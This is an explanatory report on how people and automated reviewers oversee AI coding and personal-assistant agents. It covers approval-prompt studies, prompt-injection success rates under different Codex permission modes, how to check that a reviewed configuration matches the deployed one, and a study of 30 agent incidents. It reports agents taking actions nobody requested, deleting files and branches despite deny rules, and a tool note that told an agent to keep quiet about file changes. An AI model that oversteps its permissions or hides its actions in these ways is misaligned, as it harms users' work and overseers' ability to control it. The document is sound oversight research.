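| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the automatic reviewer, only six more would have been stopped than with the reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it allowed. However, the commands that got past the reviewer may also have been harder for people to recognize.

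About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Either way, about five in six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure.

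Anthropic ran this test of its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered, whereas a developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read before approving. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

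This comparison draws on real projects, but the users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. People who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show the rate of severe harm in ordinary use.

### What approval rates can show

People rejected 3% of permission prompts in Claude Code, against 39% of plans. The low rate for permission prompts doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 commands in 100 if 99 were harmless. The same applies to the earlier 93% approval rate in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known.

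Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For these users, the automatic reviewer often checks actions that would otherwise go unreviewed.

The reviewer does worse on less obvious cases. In the earlier account, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

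Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure, since checking one important change is a different task from clicking through 50 prompts. But a manual setting doesn't ensure that the user reviews the change carefully.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Knowing about the risks probably didn't cause the difference, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers in safety-critical fields also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than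 other developers did.

### Yan's trial with 113 non-programmers

The people in Yan's August 2026 trial worked outside the software industry and supervised a simulated personal assistant. Over one scripted day, it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went beyond anything the user had requested. Yan compared three designs:

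- Case-by-case approval: 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- Automatic review: a model let eight actions through and sent ten to the user, including all seven excess actions. This group had 44 people.
- User-written rules: 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

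People who set their own rules in advance blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% under case-by-case approval, even though people might be expected to set firmer limits in advance than in the middle of a task. Automatic review blocked 54%. After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those using case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than those under automatic review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

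Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide on those actions during the day, and they usually approved them. Of the 148 excess actions carried out under user-written rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

These are the approval rates for people who saw a prompt:

| Action nobody had requested | Case by case | Automatic review | User-written rules |
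|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

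The last column leaves out anyone who had chosen "never", so it overrepresents people who were open to the action. That can't explain the whole result, because when everyone is counted, 60% of the excess actions went ahead under user-written rules, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. The reason isn't clear from Yan's data, but people who had written rules may have assumed that anything still reaching them had passed a check.

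The private-information rule was the clearest missed opportunity. No task required private information, so "never" would have blocked both private-data actions without interfering with any task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and only ten chose "never". Participants couldn't know in advance what the day's tasks would require, and "ask" looks cautious when offered between "allow" and "never". Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts that an "ask" rule would send them.

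Not every approval was a mistake. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and some may have wanted the insurance. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said earlier. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve an action after answering "never" to a similar example before the day began. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time because participants first had to write the rules. People felt equally in control under all three designs, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't have revealed the weaker protection.

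The trial involved no real money or messages. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Without those participants, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was similar, at 25.0 points.

### Why the two studies rank people differently

People approving individual actions were the weak point in Anthropic's test, but case-by-case approval blocked the most excess actions in Yan's trial. The conditions were very different:

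| | Anthropic's test | Yan's case-by-case group |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions that people refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| How often one appeared | Once in a session | 7 of 18 prompts |
| Length of the session | More than 50 prompts for some testers | 18 prompts |
| What people had to read | A command | A description in everyday language |
| What they were there to do | A coding task | Supervise the assistant |
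| Who they were | Paid professional testers | People outside the software industry |
| What counted as bad | A clearly dangerous command | An action beyond the request |

How often bad actions come up probably has a large effect on whether people keep reading permission prompts. An unrequested purchase or deletion every few prompts gives them a reason to read, but after approving 40 harmless commands, they expect the next one to be harmless too. In the app-store experiment, about a third of the warnings were for risky apps, and students who knew exactly what to look for started out rejecting 87% of those apps.

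Anthropic's testers did badly even near the start of a session, so the task may matter more than session length. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, whereas each permission prompt interrupted the testers' coding. It's also easier to see what is wrong with "Read your private messages" than with a line of shell code. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

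Automatic review also worked differently in the two studies. Anthropic's reviewer blocked commands itself, while Yan's could only allow an action or ask the user. Yan's reviewer flagged all seven excess actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, none of the seven would have gone ahead, but it would also have stopped three actions that the user needed, including the ride to the airport. Yan's trial therefore shows what happens when a model refers decisions to people, but not whether people judge better than a model that blocks actions itself.

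Anthropic's test is closer to the daily experience of a developer whose agent seldom does anything dangerous, while Yan's is closer to that of someone whose household assistant asks a few questions a day in everyday language. But even a careless assistant would probably not go beyond its instructions as often as seven actions in 18, so 60% probably overstates how much its user would catch.

### Prompts that state the consequence

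A permission prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the assistant asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the request doesn't show that the assistant has copied the raw invoices into the file.

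In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported a test of four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
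| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last design quotes the user's original restriction, then states that the attachment contains data from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with the restriction. The user can also open the log entries behind the statement.

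Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the same facts into a consequence statement lowered harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have had no effect. The statement also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

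Half of the requests in this test were harmful, which would keep almost anyone alert. People who saw one harmful request a month might stop reading a consequence statement, just as they stop reading commands. Deciding also takes about twice as long with the fuller prompts as with a short description. At the median times in the test, 50 decisions would take about 28 minutes with the consequence statement and 14 minutes with the short description.

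Software must also be able to work out a request's consequences before it can describe them to the user. Hossain and colleagues use a monitor that records which files the agent read and wrote, so it can trace report.csv back to the invoices. In a separate test, it recognized 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as unknown. With incomplete records, it caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A reassuring summary that leaves out a missed step could be worse than a bare command, because it gives the user a reason to trust the request. The prompt should therefore show what the monitor couldn't determine.

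The action that the software executes can also differ from the one the person approved, as Hossain and colleagues note.

A program such as setup.py is harder to describe, because software often can't predict what a program will do without running it. It may still know what the program can't do. If a sandbox limits the program, the prompt can state that limit:

| Situation | Prompt that shows the command | Prompt that states the possible consequence |
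|---|---|---|
| Unchecked program in a sandbox | Run `python3 setup.py`? | Run a program that nobody has checked? It can change files in this project but can't use the internet. |
| The same program without a sandbox | Run `python3 setup.py`? | Run a program that nobody has checked? It can change any file you can change, and can upload files. |
| A reply that sends immediately | Use `send_message`? | Send this reply to Dana now? You may not be able to take it back. |

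The first two commands are identical, but a user could sensibly approve one and refuse the other. As with an indicator, the wording of the request has to come from the limits the software enforces.

Everyday language isn't a complete solution. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of every action and still approved 40% of the excess ones under case-by-case approval. Even with a clear prompt, people may forget what they asked for or not mind the extra action. Quoting the original request beside the proposed action would at least let them see the difference.

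### Asking less often

Even a well-written prompt becomes routine if it appears every few minutes. An agent can ask less often if the user can still reject its changes afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for access that can't be undone, such as reading a private key. The agent can also see what each command changed and undo those changes.

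Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, YoloFS still held the changes back so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from the user. These were benchmark tasks, so it is unclear how carefully people would read a long list of changes at the end of a working day. However, developers may already prefer to judge results. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review.

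Holding changes back works for files but not for everything an assistant does. Once a password has left the computer, the assistant can't get it back. For email, a draft serves the same purpose as holding back a file change, as it did with Dana's meeting.

Approving a whole plan also replaces many small decisions with a larger one. It works best when software holds the agent to the plan, because "update the website" could cover anything from correcting a typo to deleting a page. Yan proposes narrower rules based on what people repeatedly approve. After a user approves several messages to the same colleague, the assistant could suggest sending messages to that colleague without asking, while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

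An organization can test its own prompts as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally changing a prompt's text to describe an action that nobody should approve, while ensuring nothing harmful can run. Staff should know that the tests happen, though not when. The test prompts need to be rare, because people who see one every few minutes will be as alert as Yan's participants, and the results will overstate how well they do on an ordinary day.

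## Checking that the reviewed system is the one in use

Test results, including those from planted prompts, describe one configuration of a system. Evaluators, auditors and regulators usually approve a product by name, but the same name can cover different tools, safeguards or limits, so they need to check that the system they reviewed is the one people use. Investigators' reports on the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft document what can go wrong.

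### How MCAS grew during certification

The MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of movement and to higher speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at those speeds. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer had only 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, so two activations without a correction could use all of it.

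The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, later investigated who had known about the change. The table combines the committee's account with the Inspector General's findings, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) and in The Columbian:

| Who | What they knew about the redesign |
|---|---|
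| Boeing's program leaders | They approved it on March 30, 2016 |
| FAA flight-test staff | They knew about it |
| Key FAA certification engineers | They didn't know |
| FAA staff who approved the level of pilot training | They didn't know |
| The FAA official who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | This official thought MCAS still worked as originally designed |
| Airline pilots | Their manual didn't describe MCAS at all |

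According to the committee's timeline, the redesign was approved at 8:00, and a Boeing pilot emailed the company's request about the manual to the FAA at 11:16 that morning. The committee couldn't determine whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

Boeing told the committee that it hadn't hidden MCAS. It said it had informed the FAA of the new design many times and that FAA staff had seen MCAS operate in flight tests. The committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications included the wider operating range. Boeing also updated one system description that it gave the FAA, but not the stabilizer's safety assessment. An engineer could therefore find the right or wrong limit, depending on which document they opened. JATR (2019), a review by aviation regulators from several countries, found that the documents Boeing submitted didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete function.

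The name MCAS could also mislead, because Boeing had already used it for a system on an Air Force tanker. The tanker version moved the stabilizer only once per activation, used at least two sensors and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. The MAX version could activate repeatedly, relied on one sensor at a time and didn't switch off when the pilot pulled back.

In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A later report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one of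 them, so the FAA didn't focus on it, The Columbian reported.

Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Outdated documents were only part of the cause, along with the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. JATR believed, in hindsight, that fully informed FAA staff would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger.

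The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA approved the aircraft, whereas an AI vendor often changes a product after it has been reviewed. The outdated part of the MCAS file was mostly one number and a speed range, but an assistant's effective permissions can fill hundreds of lines, and the model chooses which to use. An assistant that sends the wrong email also does far less harm than an aircraft crash. The FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft or ground it, while many AI evaluators can only publish what they find. The comparison is still useful for showing that several competent people can review a system under one name while some of them have the wrong limits for it.

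### What a model could do and what its setting allows

AI auditors have a vocabulary for this problem. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine AI systems rather than models alone, because instructions, databases and the software that links models together all affect what the system can do. They use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that a system has for influencing the world, such as internet access. They then distinguish three sets of possible behavior:

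- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do if it had any affordances one can imagine.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities add what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position.

A system's contextual capabilities are a subset of its reachable capabilities, which are a subset of its absolute capabilities. A model in cold storage, for example, has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but can't do so until someone loads and runs it. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator.

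The email assistant fits the same scheme. If it has only drafting tools, sending email is only an absolute capability. If it can also run Python programs, and one of them can find a stored mail sign-in, sending becomes reachable even though no sending tool is listed. Once someone adds that tool, sending is contextual. The model is the same in all three cases, so testing it alone would give the same result each time.

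R, the set of actions the system can complete, is closest to the reachable capabilities, but it leaves out the model's skill, which evaluators have to consider. If a vendor replaces a model with one that is better at finding software flaws, R stays the same while all three sets above may grow. A reviewer therefore has to record both the model version and the tools.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) addresses the same difficulty with a philosophical distinction between generic and specific claims about ability. The generic claim "Jian can hit a home run" can be true while the specific claim "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is false, for instance if Jian has no bat. Reports about models mostly make generic claims, but someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs a specific one, about this model with these tools in this company.

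Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, even when the software doesn't change, such as a decision to release it to many more people. They deliberately put safety ahead of cost and focus on catastrophic risks, so an office that adds a calendar tool to its email assistant doesn't need the kind of audit they have in mind. The office still needs someone to check which earlier findings the new tool affects.

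### Different results from the same model

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, measured how much configuration affects the success of prompt-injection attacks on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran 72 attack scenarios in Codex, ten times each with Auto-review and ten times each in Full Access mode. Attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with Auto-review and 137 of 720 (19.03%) with Full Access.

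Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published it to support its own permission mode, and OpenAI is a competitor. This conflict of interest matters most for comparisons between the companies' products. In the evaluation, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 0.09% succeeded on average without it. The conflict matters less for the comparison between the two Codex modes, because it uses the same model and the same attacks in both.

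The gap still doesn't measure the effect of the automatic reviewer alone, because Full Access also removes Codex's sandbox. The ten runs of each scenario also aren't independent. All 42 successes under Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios, and a different set of 72 scenarios could give a noticeably different rate. No fixed correction converts results from one mode to another, because removing the safeguard added 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but less than a tenth of a point for the Claude models.

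The evaluation also didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both Codex and Claude Code. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, which could change them.

OpenAI has published its own figures for the same model, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports. An administrator who searched for the model's resistance to prompt injection could therefore find any of these:

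| Tester | Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacks written directly by the user | About 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs | Hidden instructions, Codex 0.144.5 with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs | Hidden instructions, Codex 0.144.5 with Full Access | 19.03% |

Only the last two rows are comparable, since OpenAI used different attacks and test environments. None of the four figures is the chance that an attack will succeed in a particular company. But a security team that approved "Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol" because of the 5.83% figure would have no evidence to support that approval for developers who work in Full Access mode, where the same attacks succeeded more than three times as often.

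### One name for two models, and two names for one

In April 2025, Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version that developers could download. The experimental version ranked second, while the downloadable one ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to voters.

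This case shows how one system's result can be attributed to another system with the same name. Each version had its own longer identifier, so anyone who recorded the full identifier beside the score would have seen that it didn't match the download. The case isn't evidence about tools or permissions, because the leaderboard measures which answers people like.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are the reverse case because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

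Separate names help customers tell which set of safeguards a result applies to. An evaluator can still draw the wrong conclusion from either product's results. Fable may refuse to help with a cyberattack because of a safeguard that Mythos lacks, so the refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to help. Nor does a dangerous output from Mythos show that Fable's users could get it. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the two products share their absolute capabilities but may differ in what each can do in its setting.

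### Recording the configuration

A review should therefore begin with a record of exactly what the reviewer tested. The inventory of effective permissions supplies much of it. The reviewer adds the versions of everything that can change how the system behaves:

| Part | What to record | A difference the product name can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full version identifier, standing instructions and reasoning setting | Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick |
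| Harness | Program and version number | Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts some scripted runs in Manual mode |
| Tools | A saved copy of every definition | A connector gains a tool that deletes files |
| Scopes | The access of each credential | A GitHub sign-in covers one repository or all of them |
| Permission mode | The mode a new session starts in, and who can change it | Codex with Auto-review or with Full Access |
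| Safeguards | Version and settings of filters, sandbox and automatic reviewer | OpenAI's updated version of Auto-review |
| Environment | Network access, folders and other machines within reach | A sealed test container or an employee's laptop |

The record also needs the date, the number of times the reviewer ran each test and a list of what the review left out. Trajectory Labs' results are usable partly because Anthropic reports both program versions, the reasoning setting for each model, the number of runs and the missing browser safeguards.

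The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a test of coding agents, has a similar record. It gives the test's version and the date of its last update, the agent's two tools (a command shell and Python), the memory limit, and whether a protective instruction was switched on. It also notes that the test container had no network connection, so the results may not apply to an agent with internet access. It includes a detailed analysis of all 45 test cases for one model, but only a five-case trial run for another.

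A reviewer who can't find out one of these details should write "unknown" in that row instead of leaving it blank.

### Comparing the record with production

The next step is to fill in the same table for the system people actually use. The entries should come from the running system, because documents can be out of date, as the stabilizer's safety assessment was. For a coding agent, that means opening a new session on an employee's computer, noting the version and starting mode, listing the tools, and trying a forbidden action on a dummy file.

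Checking one computer isn't enough, because vendors often release changes to some customers before others, employees choose different modes, and the available connectors can depend on a person's group. A sample should include people in different roles and at least one person who has never changed a setting. If the sample includes three configurations, the reviewer has three systems to assess, and the original review may cover only one.

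Each comparison should be with the version the reviewer tested. Suppose a vendor makes one small change a week and someone compares each version only with the one before it. Every change may look too minor to matter, yet after six months the product could have twice as many tools and a different model.

As with connectors, only repeated tests can catch a change that the vendor makes solely in code on its own servers. A small fixed set of tests is cheap to repeat, but it detects only large changes. Suppose the true rate of successful attacks is 5.83% and the reviewer makes 20 independent attempts. The chance of seeing no successes at all is

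(1 − 0.0583)²⁰ ≈ 0.30.

At 19.03%, the chance of a clean result is about 0.015. A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the system isn't performing as badly as Codex did in Full Access mode, but it couldn't distinguish a rate of 5.83% from 3% or 8%. Checking a setting directly usually takes less work than inferring it from test results, so repeated tests are best kept for what nobody can look up.

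### Deciding which differences void the review

Before approving the product, the reviewer should decide which differences will void the approval. Afterwards, everyone involved has a reason to call a change minor. The vendor wants to keep selling the product, its users want to keep working, and the reviewer may not have time for another review.

Voiding the whole review after any difference would be simple, but approvals would then expire within days and people would stop taking them seriously. A more practical rule voids only the findings that depend on the changed part:

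| What differs from the record | Findings that no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its standing instructions | How the system behaves when given a choice | Tests of refusals, prompt injection and actions beyond the request |
| The harness | Which rules the software enforces and when it asks | Forbidden actions on harmless targets, and a check that approval prompts appear |
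| A tool or scope that allows something hard to undo | The approval as a whole | The inventory, then every test in which the new action could occur |
| A permission mode with fewer approvals | What the system does unattended | All tests of harmful actions, in the new mode |
| The automatic reviewer or a filter | Its measured rate of catching dangerous actions | The original dangerous commands, mixed with harmless ones |
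| Fewer tools or narrower scopes | Usually none about safety | A check that people can still do their work |
| Something unknown | Anything that depends on it | The same tests as if it had changed |

Changes can also interact. For example, a new tool for reading web pages adds untrusted content to an assistant that may already have private data and a way to send it out. JATR recommended that the FAA assess aircraft functions as a whole instead of piece by piece, and people reviewing an AI system have the same reason to check its full list of permissions after each change.

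The MCAS case also suggests that the reviewer, rather than the vendor, should apply the table. If vendors report only the changes they consider significant, the reviewer depends on their judgment, as the FAA depended on Boeing's. It is safer for vendors to report every difference in the recorded parts and let the reviewer sort them. This takes more of the reviewer's time, and reviewers delegate because they are short of time. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. But for AI products, software can do much of the sorting, since most rows of the record are lists or version numbers.

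A reviewer's own rules can void an approval even if the law doesn't require a new assessment, and the reverse is also possible.

### Products that change every few days

Claude Code was at version 2.1.205 when Trajectory Labs tested it in July 2026 and had reached at least 2.1.302 by early December. If Anthropic didn't skip any numbers, that is about five versions a week. No outside evaluator could repeat a full review at that rate, and many of the versions probably changed nothing that a reviewer would care about.

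An organization can hold the product at the reviewed version for a month or a quarter and test the next version before moving everyone to it. This also delays security fixes, so the organization needs a quick way to let those through. Holding the product at one version may not be enough, since the model, the automatic reviewer and the connectors can run on other companies' servers, where they may still change.

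A reviewer can also approve a set of limits instead of a single version. For example, the approval might cover any version of a coding agent that runs in a sandbox without network access, can write to only one folder and has no stored passwords. The approval remains valid after updates as long as those limits hold, which software can check every day. This works because the limits restrict the damage that even a much more skilled model could do, provided the sandbox has no flaws. It works less well for an email assistant, which has to send messages to other people to be useful and can do harm through those messages.

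The approval should name the configuration it covers and give an end date, as in "Codex 0.144.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review on, this tool list, valid until March 31". A developer who switches to Full Access can then see that the approval doesn't cover the new mode.

### When evaluators have limited access

Outside evaluators often see a different system from the one customers use. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote a post that OpenAI's communications and legal team required the company to approve. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning and received a guide to setting up the Codex harness.

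In some respects this is more access than any customer has. The railfree version can help an evaluator separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. But METR reached the model through OpenAI's API, so its results don't establish which tools, scopes and permission modes customers were using. Only the customers or OpenAI could supply that information. METR disclosed the confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's right of approval at the top of its post, so readers can take them into account.

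An evaluator can partly check that the reviewed system matches the one in use by buying an ordinary account and repeating a few tests there. If the results differ from those on the version the vendor supplied, the two are probably configured differently, though the evaluator may not be able to tell how. This check would also expose a vendor that submitted a specially prepared version for testing.

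A vendor that won't reveal its configuration could still provide a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. The vendor would publish one for the reviewed configuration and a new one whenever the live configuration changed. Outsiders could then see that something had changed without seeing the configuration itself. They would still have to trust that the vendor had calculated the code from the system its customers use, unless a regulator or auditor with the right to inspect that system could check.

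## Finding out what went wrong and regaining control

Even a well-reviewed agent will sometimes do something unexpected, and someone then has to stop it, find the cause and repair the damage. The most detailed evidence of this process comes from developers who described such incidents in public. Yan's study of coding agents, the source of several earlier examples, reconstructs 30 of these incidents.

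### From 1,161 reports to 30 episodes

The reports come from GitHub, where users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI post problems as "issues" and developers reply. Yan first chose 16 issues that looked informative, without recording why, and drew 15 episodes from them. A broader search then returned 1,161 issues, including the first 16. A script scored each issue for signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation about control, and an attempt to intervene or recover, and marked 608 as promising. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked new issues and included 15, which supplied the other 15 episodes.

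An issue qualified only if an action, or a change in the agent's controls, had real consequences and a boundary or recovery feature seemed to have failed. The counts can't show how often agents fail, because Yan didn't look at sessions that went well. Yan was still finding new technical problems in the last 30 issues read, five in all, so the study probably missed other kinds of failure.

### What people relied on and where it failed

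Yan calls the boundary that a person relies on when they let an agent continue without asking a "perceived control contract". Users seldom knew what enforced it. They expected an outcome, such as seeing a list before the agent deleted anything, and treated a written request, a setting and a habit as equally strong. Yan sorts the differences between what they relied on and what the software enforced into four gaps:

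| Gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken control: the user understood an enforced limit correctly, but it failed | 3 | A Codex user kept certain system variables away from the agent, but a saved snapshot restored them |
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing turned off a user's project permissions for three days, while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem |
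| Instruction mistaken for an enforced rule | 5 | A user told Gemini CLI to spare recent files and show a list before deleting, but it deleted thousands of current notes |
| Unseen capability: the user didn't know the software could do this at all | 5 | A background history feature woke a display 42 times overnight |

The deleted notes had no backup. A commenter pointed out that the user's instruction had no punctuation and could be misread, so Yan treats the case as one of an ambiguous request and a missing confirmation step rather than simple disobedience.

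Yan also records where each boundary failed, which shows where a repair would have to go. The counts here come from the study's index of episodes:

| Stage | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: the model receives its written rules | 4 | Rules in a project folder never loaded |
| Permission: software decides whether to allow an action | 5 | Deny rules were listed but not applied |
| Interface: the screen or a tool informs the user and the agent | 5 | A tool's note falsely blamed the user or another program for file changes and told the agent to keep quiet about it |
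| Executor: a command runs | 6 | A command to move folders failed, so the agent deleted the originals and five project folders were lost |
| Saved state: stored snapshots, sign-ins or schedules change the conditions | 5 | A schedule limited to 17 runs started 116, by the user's count |
| Recovery: the product resumes a task or restores earlier work | 5 | A resumed task showed an old history as if it were current |

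All three broken controls failed at the permission or saved-state stage, where users have most reason to think that software is enforcing the limit.

### Two rules that didn't protect anything

In the Gemini CLI case described earlier, the program listed a developer's 14 deny rules as active but didn't apply them to shell commands, and the agent twice deleted a local branch. A contributor to the project reproduced the problem, though Yan didn't find the exact defect in the code.

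The developer restored the branch from a copy on a server, so little was lost. But any work that existed only on the local branch would have disappeared. Yan therefore rates the damage an action could have caused separately from the damage it did cause. An investigator who looked only at the actual damage might close this case as minor, even though the server copy, not the rule, limited the harm.

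The list of active rules showed that the program had read them. To learn whether they worked, the developer would have had to ask the agent to delete a dummy branch.

The second case is harder to catch with a test. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in folders within a project and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there, as the product's documentation described. Events then went as follows:

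1. The agent ran in auto mode, which told it to prefer shell commands for reading and writing files.
2. The folder rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool, so they never reached the model.
3. A shell command wrote an invisible character into a text file and corrupted it.
4. The corrupted file went into the project's history, onto a server and into the backups.
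5. Days later, the user noticed that Git, the program that tracks versions of the files, was treating the text file as binary data.
6. The user restored the file from a backup, which brought the corruption back.

If the user had tested the rules by asking Claude to open a file with the reading tool, the rules would have loaded and the test could have passed. A useful test has to access files the same way the agent does in ordinary work. Even if the rules had loaded, they might not have prevented the corruption, because they were written instructions the model could fail to follow.

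Yan classifies this as unclear enforcement because the part that loads rules worked as designed. A user who relied on the documentation could fairly call it a bug. The split between 17 cases of unclear enforcement and three broken controls depends on judgments like this. Yan made them alone, without the planned second round of coding to check them. Still, more reliable software wouldn't have helped the user with the folder rules, who needed to know which file operations the rules covered.

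### When people noticed

None of the 30 reports describes someone noticing a problem before the action began. In nine, the user noticed while it was happening, and in five, after the action but before it had further effects. In the other 16, the user noticed only after damage had occurred.

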